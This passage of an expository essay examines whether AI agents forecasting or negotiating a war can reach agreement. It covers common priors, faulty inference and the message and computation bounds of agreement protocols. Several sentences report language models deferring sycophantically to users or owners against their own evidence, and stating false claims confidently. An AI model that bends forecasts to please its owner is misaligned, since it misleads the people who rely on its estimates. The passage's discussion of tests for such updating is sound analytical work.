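Agents that negotiate over money are in a better position, since they can usually change the sum. In a lawsuit, for example, a company could let its agent raise or lower an offer after an independent expert had examined both sides' evidence. The agents would need authority to change the terms enough to reflect the expert's findings.

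## Do AI agents share a prior and reason without error?

The models of war above give both sides the same prior, and most assume that both reason correctly from it. Without a common prior, two sides can disagree about the odds even when neither has any secrets. In the earlier example, side 1 starts by giving itself a 0.7 chance of victory, while side 2 gives side 1 only 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, no fixed division gives both sides as much as they expect from war, and they have no information left to exchange.

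### The case for a common prior

Aumann argued in 1998 that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman 2015, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*). On this view, two people with exactly the same evidence would hold the same opinions. Fey and Ramsay rely on the same idea when they count a leader's personal background as information.

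There is also a practical argument for assuming a common prior. The game theorist Ziv Hellman quotes the worry that different priors give a theorist "sufficient freedom as to be capable of generating virtually any outcome". A historian who can choose each government's prior can explain any war after the fact. In Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's 2004 bargaining model, governments start from different priors and may fight as a result. Fey and Ramsay's *The Common Priors Assumption* (2006) comments on that model, and Smith and Stam replied the same year. In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay concede that different priors could produce war even when both sides must consent to it, but they object that such a model does not explain where the difference came from.

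The worry that anything can happen once priors differ is somewhat exaggerated, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, also by Hellman, disputes it. In the bargaining model, for example, two sides with priors of 0.7 and 0.55 for side 1's victory can still settle if neither has private information and war costs each 0.1.

Shared experience may not remove a difference in priors, because agents may disagree about what that experience means. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) examines the claim that it eventually will, which is another common defense of assuming a shared prior. Suppose two agents both think a rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the rival then pulls back some troops. Agent 1 believes a weak rival is twice as likely as a strong one to do this. Agent 2 suspects a trap and believes a strong rival is twice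 as likely to do it. After one withdrawal, Agent 1 puts the chance that the rival is weak at 2/3, and Agent 2 puts it at 1/3. After three, if they treat each as separate evidence, they are at 8/9 and 1/9.

### Whether the assumption means anything

In the standard theory of rational choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent's choices reveal both its utilities and its probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities, but not probabilities, differ from person to person. One answer is that forecasts, unlike tastes, can be wrong, but this doesn't show that two people with the same evidence must make the same forecast.

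Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a meaningful interpretation. If the prior is only a theorist's way of recording agents' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then no agent ever held it, and it is unclear what it would mean for two agents to share one. If the prior is instead an opinion that agents held before they learned anything, Gul considers the approach "distinctively non-Bayesian". Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, agrees that Aumann's defense is purely formal and proposes reinterpreting the assumption as a claim that the agents reason symmetrically. This claim is easier to defend for two copies of one program than for two governments.

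Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond to this kind of objection by restating the assumption in terms of agents' actual beliefs. In one version, for a finite number of states, two agents' beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet between them that both expect to profit from in every state. An outsider can look for such a bet without knowing anything about the agents' past.

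Questioning the agents would not settle whether they share a prior. An outsider could ask each agent for its estimate, then for what it thinks the rival's estimate is, and so on for any fixed number of steps. As long as neither prior excludes a state that the other allows, some model with a common prior would produce the same answers. To find out, the outsider has to control what the agents know, which is much easier with software than with governments.

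According to Lederman, the argument that rational agents should have the same prior shows at most that they do, not that they know they do. An agent learns from its rival's behavior by working out what the rival would believe in each state, so it needs to know the rival's prior. Two copies of a model on opposite sides of a dispute could not make full use of their similarity unless each knew the other was a copy.

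### When different priors lead to a bet

Different priors do not always give agents a reason to trade. In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994), the conditions for no trade depend on whether the agents have already made every useful trade before receiving private information, after receiving it, or after everyone has seen all the information. Companies can sometimes trade on their differences beforehand, as Milgrom and Stokey's traders did, but governments seldom can. For example, two companies could agree on how to divide a future patent before either commissioned a forecast of who would win in court. The agreement would already reflect any difference in their opinions at the time, so only differences over the meaning of later evidence would remain.

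A settlement can also be a bet. In the example with priors of 0.7 and 0.4, the sides could hold a much less destructive contest for the whole prize. If each side thinks it is as likely to win this contest as the war, side 1 expects 0.7 from it and side 2 expects 0.6. They expect only 0.6 and 0.5 from war, so both prefer the contest, even though no fixed division would satisfy them both. Different priors therefore lead to war only if the sides cannot find or enforce such a contest. AI agents could jointly run a simulation for this purpose, but a government that lost the simulated war might still fight a real one.

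Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that common knowledge of rationality prevents speculative trade even when priors differ. They must mean something demanding by rationality, because agents with priors of 0.7 and 0.4 would both take an even-money bet if each simply maximized its own expected winnings. The result fails if one party assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. Governments in a crisis usually have at least that much doubt about each other, so the result gives little reason to expect them to avoid war.

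### Whether an agent can defend a prior that arose by chance

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson offers a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. He then asks what each must believe about how those priors arose.

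Hanson uses the term "pre-prior" for the opinion an agent might have held before it was given any prior. His "pre-rationality" condition requires that if the agent updated its pre-prior on learning which priors everyone received, it would arrive at the prior it actually has. With two agents, the condition for agent 1 is q1(E | p1, p2) = p1(E), where q1 is agent 1's pre-prior, p1 and p2 are the two priors and E is any event.

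For example, suppose forecasting agent 1 starts with a 0.7 probability that side 1 would win a war and agent 2 starts with 0.4. Suppose also that agent 1 believes a coin toss decided which of them got which prior.

1. By the condition, agent 1's pre-prior must give side 1 a 0.7 chance of winning if the toss came out as it did.
2. If the toss had gone the other way, agent 1 would have started with 0.4, so its pre-prior must give side 1 a 0.4 chance in that case.
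3. But a coin toss has no bearing on who would win a war, so the two numbers should be equal.

Agent 1 therefore cannot consistently believe in the coin toss and keep its 0.7. To keep it, agent 1 would have to believe that it would have started with a lower number only if side 1 had been weaker. Hanson applies this to people who inherit a tendency to optimism. Siblings receive their genes at random, so an optimist has no reason to think that the optimism went to the sibling whose prospects justified it.

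Agents can still disagree rationally if they also disagree about the origins of their priors. For example, a company might sincerely believe that its model learned from better data than its rival's, and the model might have grounds to believe the same. The title of Hanson's later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, is therefore a little too strong.

It is harder to say what an agent should do once it finds that its prior fails the test. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example by Wei Dai in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot violates no law of probability, yet its belief is plainly arbitrary. The essay supports Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position but, like Wei Dai, concludes that the condition doesn't show how to correct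 it. Here the obvious correction is to average the two possible priors to one-half. This would be harder for a trained model, which has no list of the other models it might have been.

### Which errors in reasoning keep the peace

Even agents with the same prior may reason badly. Fey and Ramsay's Theorem 2 shows that some errors are harmless when war requires both sides' consent. The sides still need a common prior, and war must still be a public event, but their information no longer has to form a partition. It must meet two weaker conditions:

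- A side never rules out the true state.
- Its information sets are nested. An information set is the group of states that the side considers possible on a given occasion, and any two of these sets either have no states in common or one lies entirely inside the other.

A leader who ignores bad news can meet both conditions. In the example of the two armies, suppose side 1 notices when its troops are good but disregards any report that they are poor. With good troops, it considers two states possible and puts its chance of winning at 0.7. With poor troops, it considers all four states possible and puts its chance at 0.55, which is only the average over the four states but is still higher than the correct estimate of 0.4.

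The proof of Fey and Ramsay's first theorem adds up over cells that do not overlap, so it does not directly apply to information sets that do. For each state in which war occurs, they instead take the largest information set that contains it. Because the sets are nested, these largest sets do not overlap, and together they cover every state with war. The side was willing to fight on each of them, so the same addition leads to the same contradiction.

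Their appendix shows what can happen if the sets are not nested. There are four states, and side 1 wins in the even-numbered ones.

| State | Prior | Winner | States side 1 considers | Side 1's estimate of its own victory | States side 2 considers | Side 2's estimate of its own victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | side 2 | 1, 2 | 3/5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 3/8 | side 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4/7 |
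| 3 | 1/4 | side 2 | 2, 3 | 3/5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | side 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Side 1's sets for states 1 and 3 both contain state 2, but neither set contains the other. In state 1, side 1 fails to reason that it would have known for certain if the state were 2, so the state must be 1. A perfect reasoner would make this inference and settle.

Suppose that a settlement gives side 1 a share r and that war costs each side c. Side 1 is willing to fight in all of the first three states if 3/5 − c is at least r. Side 2 is willing if 4/7 − c is at least 1 − r, so r must be at least 3/7 + c. (The working paper prints this bound as 4/7 + c, apparently by mistake.) War can therefore occur whenever r lies between 3/7 + c and 3/5 − c. Such values exist if c is at most 3/35, or about 0.086. With the printed bound, war could occur only if c were at most 1/70, or about 0.014, so the example works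 for a wider range of costs than the paper suggests.

If an even split is available and war costs each side 0.05, for instance, side 1 expects at least 0.55 from war and side 2 expects about 0.52, so both fight in the first three states. Side 2's estimate is correct, but side 1 wins only three-sevenths of these wars and gets about 0.38 on average, because its estimate always includes the one favorable state.

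If side 1 instead considered states 1, 2 and 3 all possible when the state was 3, its sets would be nested. It would then estimate its chance of winning in state 3 at 3/7 and fight there only if r were at most 3/7 − c, which is incompatible with side 2's condition. Side 1 could not fight only in states 1 and 2 either, because side 2 would then win two-fifths of the wars and would fight only if r were at least 3/5 + c, while side 1 would still fight only if r were at most 3/5 − c.

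In the original example, side 1 causes a war in state 3 because it correctly rules out state 1, in which it would lose, but fails to rule out state 2, in which it would win. An agent that could rule out neither state would be less dangerous, even though it would know less.

The other condition is easier to break. An agent that is certain its rival has no air defenses, when the rival does have them, has ruled out the true state. Language models sometimes state false claims with complete confidence, and Theorem 2 does not rule out war if an agent acts on one of them.

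### Different priors or faulty inference?

Fey and Ramsay also prove that for any finite game in which agents share a prior but process information badly, there is an equivalent game in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa. Two games are equivalent in this sense if every action has the same expected payoff, given the agents' beliefs, in corresponding states.

In the four-state example, side 1's decision to fight in state 1 doesn't by itself show that side 1 missed an inference. Side 1 would also fight if it reasoned perfectly from a prior under which the report it receives in state 1 comes before victory three times out of five. Under side 2's prior, the same report would always come before defeat.

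For the reverse translation, Fey and Ramsay make two copies of every state, one for each side, and assume that each side considers only its own copies possible. A single prior can then represent both sides' opinions, because the probabilities it gives to each side's copies represent that side's opinions. But this requires a serious error, because when the true state is one of side 1's copies, side 2 has ruled it out. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't imply that differences in priors are usually harmless.

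Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste. But the difference has practical consequences for designers of AI agents, because a good reasoner will change its estimate when someone points out an inference it missed, while an agent with an unusual prior can accept every step of the argument and still disagree.

### What counts as a trained model's prior

A language model does not contain a list of possible states of the world with a probability for each. If its training data were treated as information, as Fey and Ramsay treat a leader's background, its prior would be whatever its design and random initial settings implied before training, which would be useless for forecasting a war. A model also cannot list everything it learned in training so that a rival could take it into account.

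For conflict forecasts, it is more useful to treat everything a model brings to a new case as its prior. This prior can be described by the probability of victory the model would give for each file of evidence it might receive. For practical purposes, two models share a prior if they give the same probability whenever they receive the same complete file. This definition does not separate priors from habits of inference, but the equivalence result implies that behavior alone could not separate them.

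Two copies of one model come closest to passing this test, but their answers can still vary with the wording of the prompt or with random sampling. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard record of AI agents' reasoning. They call applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem", and they regard agents built from one base model as strongly correlated sources of belief that only approximate a common prior.

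Two copies that pass the test can still fight. Both sides in the four-state example had exactly the same prior, and they fought because one side made a faulty inference. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes it harder for one to correct another. Chang and Chang estimate how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.9, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters.

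Models from different developers are less likely to share errors, but also less likely to share a prior. They don't need to agree exactly, as long as the gap between their estimates is smaller than the combined costs of war. A neutral tester could give both models a large set of invented case files and measure how often the gap exceeded those costs. When it did, each developer could claim that its own training was better, and Hanson's argument allows this kind of dispute about the origins of priors.

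In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers a common prior too strong an assumption even for an AI system and the person it works with. Nayebi measures the distance between two priors by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. If the only states are victory and defeat for side 1, priors that put victory at 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.6 apart. Agents can reach approximate agreement from any distance if they exchange enough messages, although the number needed may grow with the number of states. This result applies to agents that are trying to agree, and a side whose high estimate helps it in bargaining has less reason to take part.

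Fine-tuning, in which an owner trains an existing model further on its own material, could give two agents that began as the same model different information or different priors. Suppose two rival governments each fine-tune a copy of one model. If each uses its own military archives, the copies have different private information, and each can still learn from the other's behavior. But if each government also rewards the answers its generals like, it changes its copy's prior for reasons unrelated to the war. By Hanson's argument, a copy that knew this would have no good reason to keep any confidence this added.

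### Testing whether models update correctly

Owners might produce such optimism without meaning to. Chang and Chang cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models deferred to users against their own evidence. A model that did this while advising both sides could give each a confident forecast from the same facts. They also cite studies in which models did worse on familiar problems when the wording changed superficially. A Bayesian's estimate would change only if the new wording contained information. These studies tested earlier models, and mathematical ability has improved greatly since, but an agent that is very good at mathematics can still defer to its owner.

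*TRACE* proposes several checks that could be applied to an exchange of forecasts, but reports no results for them. In one, a tester repeats the exchange with the speaking order or the agents' roles changed and counts how often the verdict changes. In another, the tester removes a decisive piece of evidence, which should change the verdict, and separately removes a purely rhetorical passage, which should not.

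Another measure is the share of the total movement in an agent's estimate that happens in turns with new evidence. If an estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.55 after a new intelligence report and then to 0.5 after the rival repeats its position, the share is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. Chang and Chang would treat the remaining 25% as a sign of sycophancy.

This measure would give wrong results for the exchanges that Aumann's theorem describes, because in them a rival's estimate is itself evidence. In Aumann's four-state example, side 2 correctly moves from 1/3 to 1/2 after hearing side 1 repeat an estimate of 1/2. The record contains no new document, so the measure would count all of that movement as unwarranted. A fairer test would use invented cases like this one, where the tester can calculate how far a perfect reasoner should move after each announcement.

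## How many messages and how much computation agreement takes

With four possible states of the world, anyone can work out by hand how much a perfect reasoner should change its estimate after each announcement. A real war has more possible states than anyone could list. Aumann's theorem describes only the end of a conversation, so it doesn't establish how many messages two agents would need to reach agreement, or whether any computer could work out what to say next.

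### Why an honest exchange ends in agreement

In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied a conversation in which two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimate of the same event, and each updates on what it hears. If the number of states is finite, their estimates become equal after a finite number of announcements.

Aumann's example has four equally likely states, a to d, and side 1 wins in a and d. Side 1 can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and side 2 can tell only whether it is d. This time side 1 speaks first. Each number in the table is the announced chance that side 1 wins.

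| True state | Side 1 announces | Side 2 announces | Side 1 announces | Side 2 announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Side 1's first announcement of 1/2 rules out nothing, because side 1 would have announced it in every state. If the true state is a, the exchange then continues as before. Side 2 announces 1/3, which rules out d. Side 1 announces 1/2 again, which rules out c, and side 2 moves to 1/2.

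The general proof works by counting the announcements that rule out at least one state. Each such announcement by side 1 eliminates at least one whole cell of side 1's partition, so the number of these announcements is less than the number of cells. The same holds for side 2. If two announcements in a row rule out nothing, each side's estimate is the same in every remaining state. Both estimates are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

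This proof's limit on the number of announcements is much higher than many conversations need. If each side privately knows the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, each has about a million cells, and the limit is in the millions. In the example of the two armies, if side 1 has good troops, it reveals this by announcing 0.7. If side 2's troops are also good, it replies with 0.5, and they agree after two messages.

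Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that these conversations are very unlike ordinary arguments. An agent that has just announced an estimate should expect the reply to equal that estimate on average, whereas people in a real dispute rarely expect to win their opponent over completely. For example, when side 1 announces 0.7, side 2 will put side 1's chance at 0.5 if side 2's own troops are good and at 0.9 if they are poor, and these average 0.7. A tester could check a pair of AI agents this way on invented cases, since the replies to announcements of 0.7 should average 0.7 whatever the private evidence was.

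### How many announcements are enough

Aaronson proved that agreement does not require an absurdly long conversation. He had suspected that it might, which would have explained why honest people keep disagreeing. Let ε be the largest gap between their estimates that the two agents can tolerate, and let δ be the probability, under their shared prior, that their estimates still differ by more than ε. Then 1/(δε²) announcements always suffice, regardless of the number of states or how much either agent knows. People often shorten this to "about 1/ε²", which treats δ as fixed.

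The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over all states. The average estimate stays equal to the prior. But as the agent learns more, its estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises the average square.

After side 1 makes an announcement, side 2 knows everything in it. The average square of side 2's estimate then exceeds that of side 1's by the average squared gap between them. In the example of the two armies, the average square is 0.325 for side 1's first estimate and 0.35 for side 2's reply, and the difference of 0.025 is the average squared gap. If the two estimates are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the average square has risen by at least δε². It cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by that much at most 1/(δε²) times.

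The same argument can cut the limit on the number of announcements to a quarter. The average square starts no lower than the square of the prior probability and ends no higher than the prior probability itself, so it can rise by at most 1/4.

For a forecast of war, the natural value of ε is the total cost of fighting, because that is the largest gap between the two sides' forecasts that still allows a settlement. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, ε is 0.2.

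| Chance that the sides are still too far apart (δ) | Announcements needed at most, by Aaronson's limit | Announcements needed at most, by the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 13 |
| 10% | 250 | 63 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 625 |

Diplomats who exchanged one message a day would need about eight months to exchange 250, while two programs could exchange 2,500 in seconds. The limit is proportional to the inverse square of the cost of fighting, so it is higher for less costly conflicts. If fighting cost the two sides only 0.04 in total, as a limited attack on computer networks might, Aaronson's limit at δ = 10% would rise from 250 to 6,250.

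The failure rate δ is an average over all states, including those in which the sides would never have fought. In the example of the two armies, both sides have good troops only a quarter of the time. An overall failure rate of 10% could fall entirely on those cases, and the sides would then fail to agree in 40% of them. To bring the rate in those cases down to 10%, δ would have to be 2.5%, which raises Aaronson's limit to 1,000 announcements. Aaronson conjectures that if the agents had to nearly agree in every state, the length of the conversation could grow with the amount they know. The guarantee also relies on the prior being right about the world, because otherwise the true state may be one that both agents considered very unlikely.

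An estimate can have endless decimal places, so Aaronson also counts bits. In one version, each agent says only whether its estimate is above, below or close to that of an outsider who shares the prior and has heard only the conversation. Each message takes two bits, and the agents need at most 3072/(δε²) messages. With ε at 0.2 and δ at 10%, that is 768,000 messages, or about 190 kilobytes. In another version, the agents round their estimates and add a little random noise, and 500 messages of 11 bits are enough, which is less than a kilobyte in all.

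Nobody has shown that a conversation about an expensive war must be long. Aaronson proves that agreement within a tolerance ε sometimes takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits under any procedure, but that is only a few bits when ε is 0.2. He also constructs a case in which taking turns needs almost 1/ε² announcements, because each fact that settles one difference makes another fact relevant. Even in that case, two deliberately noisy messages would be enough. The construction also requires a small ε, because its formula gives each side less than one private fact when ε is 0.2 and reaches one fact only when ε is about 0.04.

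### The work behind each message

To interpret an announcement, an agent must know what its rival would have announced in every other state. If 300 yes-or-no facts are relevant to the war, there are 2^300 states, too many for any computer to go through.

Aaronson therefore asks what agents with limited computing power could do. He assumes that they have two abilities. Given a full description of a state, they can calculate the chance of victory in it. They can also draw random states from those that either side would consider possible. An agent then proceeds as follows:

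1. It draws many states that it cannot rule out.
2. For each of these, it draws many states that its rival could not rule out if that state were the true one. It continues in this way, with one layer of draws for each message to come.
3. When an announcement arrives, it uses the draws to estimate what the rival would have said in each state, and gives more weight to the states that fit.
4. It adds random noise to its own estimate before announcing it. Without the noise, a tiny sampling error could push the estimate over a rounding boundary and change the message.

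Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the resulting conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The time required does not depend on how many facts there are, but each layer multiplies the number of draws, and the total grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). In Aaronson's example, where ε and δ are both 0.5, the conversation takes more than 2^36,864 steps. With ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, his formula gives a number of steps that is roughly 430 million digits long.

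These figures apply to one very demanding method, and Aaronson does not prove that agents need that many steps. He conjectures that the exponent could fall to about 1/(δε²), which is 250 here, but 2^250 steps would still be far too many to run. He also thinks real agents could probably sample directly from the states that fit the conversation so far, which his method does not allow.

A smaller model of the war avoids the problem. If two agents describe the war with 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible states, and one pass through them after each announcement updates every estimate. For 250 announcements, that is about 250 million simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. But the agents must use the same small model. If one leaves out the weather and the other leaves out morale, they no longer share a prior. After finding that long conversations do not explain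 persistent disagreement among people, Aaronson similarly called the assumption of a common prior "fundamentally misguided".

### A track record instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning. In each of a long series of cases, a person and a model exchange estimates until the estimates are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome. The estimates must satisfy conversation calibration, which means that each forecast stays calibrated given the one just before it. For example, among all past cases in which side 2 gave side 1 a 0.4 chance of winning and side 1 replied with 0.7, side 1 must have won 70%.

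If side 1 won 70% of those cases, the average squared error is 0.21 for the 0.7 forecasts and 0.30 for the 0.4 forecasts. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between the forecasts. So whenever many replies differ from the previous estimate by more than ε, the average squared error falls by a definite amount. Because it cannot fall below zero, most conversations must soon end in agreement. After enough cases, all but a share δ of them end within 2/(δε²) rounds, which is 500 when ε is 0.2 and δ is 10%. The final forecasts are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

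The method takes little computation. A program can take its opening forecast from any model. For later rounds, it keeps a separate record for each round and each narrow range of the other party's last estimate, and chooses forecasts that offset the errors in that record. It can do this however the other party behaves, but agreement requires both parties to be calibrated, so a rival that always announced 0.9 would never reach agreement.

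This approach requires on the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶) past cases, the same expression that appears in Aaronson's exponent. With the figures used here, that is 15.6 million cases with known outcomes, and the constant in the proof raises it to more than 200 billion. There have been far fewer wars than that. Simulated wars could supply the missing cases, but the forecasts would then be calibrated to the simulator. A company that settles large numbers of similar small claims would have more cases to use, but still fewer than the proof requires. Even a long enough record would give little assurance about one particular war, because the guarantee covers only 90% of the series and that war could be in the other 10%.

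Collina and colleagues do have a result for a single case, but it assumes the common prior that the track record was meant to replace. They show that a Bayesian with a correct prior is automatically conversation calibrated. Two Bayesians who share such a prior can treat their case as the first in an endless series drawn from that prior. Most conversations in the series are short, and the first is no different from the rest, so it is probably short too. With probability 1 − δ, the two Bayesians agree within 3/(δε²) rounds, which is 750 rounds in this example.

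In another version, the parties name only the action they consider best, and about 1/(δε) rounds are enough, where ε now measures how much worse one action is than another. This version fits a general and an advisory program that want the same outcome, but not enemies, because the theorem assumes a single set of preferences.

Naming an action can also hold back information that an estimate would convey. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, who also run tests with language models, prove this for a chain of facts that can be recast as a forecast of war. There are three facts, b1, b2 and b3, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Side 1 knows the first and third, and side 2 knows the second. Side 1's chance of winning is

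0.5 + 0.20 × b1 + 0.15 × b1 × b2 + 0.10 × b1 × b2 × b3.

Suppose b2 is −1 and the other two are +1, so the true chance is 0.45. If the sides exchange estimates, they announce 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, and then agree. If they only name the more likely winner, both keep naming side 1. Their estimates stay at 0.70 and 0.55, and if war cost them 0.1 in total, no settlement would satisfy both.

Two estimates can be close together without being accurate. In a follow-up paper, *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study when the final forecast is as accurate as one based on both parties' evidence. They require more of each party's forecasts than calibration. When cases are grouped by a party's own forecast and the other's previous one, the party's forecasts must do at least as well in every group as any rule from a chosen set that uses that party's evidence.

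It also requires that whenever some rule based on the combined evidence beats a constant forecast, a rule based on one party's evidence alone beats it too, at least slightly. The final forecasts are then as accurate over the series as the best of the combined rules. For two Bayesians with a common prior, the forecast they agree on is at least as accurate as any linear rule, such as a scoring system that adds points for troops, supplies and allies. The condition on the evidence fails when two facts are uninformative separately but together determine the outcome.

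### More parties, more questions and different priors

Wars often involve allies, so more than two agents may need to agree. For N agents who talk only to their neighbors in a network, Aaronson's limit is on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives a limit of 2n/(δε²) rounds for n parties if one party and each of the others are calibrated with each other. With five parties, that is 2,500 rounds in this example. A group of AI agents could easily handle either number.

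Nayebi allows the priors to differ. For two agents and one question, agreement then takes at most on the order of D + 1/(δ²ε²) messages, where D is the number of states. The agents first exchange messages until their remaining beliefs are consistent with some common prior, which accounts for the D term, and then proceed as in Aaronson's method. With a million states, the first stage could take about a million messages and the second about 2,500, ignoring constants. With 2^300 states, the first stage could take more messages than could ever be sent. Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages add exponential delays.

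This result is less reassuring than it looks, even for a small model, because the proof assumes that if the agents still disagree, one of them will soon receive a message surprising enough to rule out some possibility. Agents with different priors may still disagree when they have nothing left to rule out, like the two sides with priors of 0.7 and 0.4 and no private information.

Nayebi also proves a lower limit on the communication needed for agreement, on the order of MN² × log(1/ε) bits for N agents, M separate questions and a tolerance of ε. For two agents with one question and a tolerance of 0.2, this is a few bits. Ten agents with a thousand questions would need about 230,000 bits, which is still trivial. The limit matters only when the number of agents or questions is astronomically large.

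The N² also seems too high. The proof counts messages separately for every pair of agents, although one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, the answer depends on the sum of everyone's private numbers. One agent could collect these numbers, suitably rounded, and send the total back to the others, which would take about 2N messages.

### Designing a better conversation

Exchanging estimates is only one way to share information. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best conversation of any kind. Two agents each make a private observation and send messages, and a third then chooses an action that gives all three the same reward. There are far too many possible conversations to try them all, because even a single yes-or-no message can divide an agent's possible observations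 in exponentially many ways.

Their solution is to sort each agent's observations into a limited number of groups, chosen so that any short conversation leads to almost the same reward as it would if the agents used their full observations. Each agent then reports only its group. If the shortest conversation that achieves a given reward takes k bits, this method comes close to that reward with a number of bits that grows exponentially in k. They also show that, for perfect decisions, no fast method can avoid this kind of growth unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

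The exponential growth is tolerable when k is small. Suppose the choice is to settle or fight, and the agents accept a loss of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the shortest useful conversation takes 5 bits, the formula gives about 1,600 bits before constants. If it takes 20 bits, the formula gives about 52 million bits, still only a few megabytes. The search for the groups is a bigger obstacle because it starts from a complete list of the possible observations, so these agents, like Aaronson's, need a small model of the war.

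Bedaywi and colleagues also find that agents who stop talking once they agree can stop too soon. In some of their examples, the agents agree on an action at once but get very little of the reward that a short conversation could have earned them. Aaronson counts messages only until the estimates first come close, and later messages may drive them apart again. Reaching an agreement that no further message would disturb can take longer than sending all the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agents whose estimates come close stay fairly close if, roughly, each side's information adds less the more the other has already revealed. Two sides in a dispute can avoid the problem more simply by signing a settlement as soon as their estimates allow one.

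This work assumes that the agents share a reward, which makes it less useful to enemies. It would suit an arbitration panel whose experts have seen different parts of the evidence, or two advisers to one government. But a side in a dispute gains when the other concedes too much, so it may not want the best joint decision.

### Which limits matter for a single forecast

The number of messages is not a real obstacle for two AI agents forecasting the same war, and neither is computing power as long as both use a model with a few million states. Computing power becomes an obstacle if each agent insists on using everything it has learned about war, because that knowledge does not come as a list of states. A track record cannot replace the common model, since the same war does not happen millions of times. The agents therefore first need a shared simulation with an agreed list of inputs, which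 their owners could settle on before any crisis.

With such a simulation, though, exchanging estimates rather than evidence would save little time. If the inputs are 20 yes-or-no facts, an honest agent could send all its private answers in 20 bits or fewer, and its rival could run the simulation and send back the result. Even a large archive of evidence would take only hours to transfer. Governments would exchange estimates mainly to keep their evidence secret, but a precise estimate may soon reveal it. Side 1 reveals the quality of its troops as soon as it announces 0.7, so its owner may prefer to say nothing or to announce a different number.

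## Agreement without common knowledge, and agreement on a wrong estimate

Aumann's theorem requires exact common knowledge, which agents on a real network rarely have. A message may go missing, and either agent may suspect that the other has lied or made a mistake. Small doubts like these have little effect on agreement about the odds, but they can ruin a plan that needs both sides to act together. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two perfect reasoners can agree that each side has a 50% chance of winning when they could work out the winner by combining their evidence.

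### How close to common knowledge is close enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with a high degree of belief. A side p-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if both sides p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end. To check this without following the endless chain, it is enough to find a set of states E, containing the true one, such that in every state in E both sides give E and the fact each a probability of at least p.

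In the two-army example, a side with good troops thinks there is an even chance that its rival's troops are good too. So when both sides have good troops, their estimates are common 1/2-belief.

Monderer and Samet proved that if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p. For the two armies, p is 0.5, so the older limit is 1, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, and the newer limit is 0.5. The armies put side 1's chance of winning at 0.7 and 0.4, a gap of 0.3, which is within both limits.

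Neeman's proof adapts Aumann's:

1. Let S1 be the states in which side 1 gives E a probability of at least p, and define S2 in the same way for side 2. Side 1's posterior is the same number, r1, throughout S1, since otherwise it would know that the claim about the posteriors was false. So r1 is the prior probability of victory given S1, and r2 is the prior probability of victory given S2.
2. E lies inside both S1 and S2. Given either of them, the other therefore has a probability of at least p.
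3. Let m be the probability of victory where S1 and S2 overlap. The overlap has a weight of at least p in r1, and the rest contributes something between 0 and 1. So r1 lies between p × m and p × m + (1 − p). The same is true of r2, so they differ by at most 1 − p.

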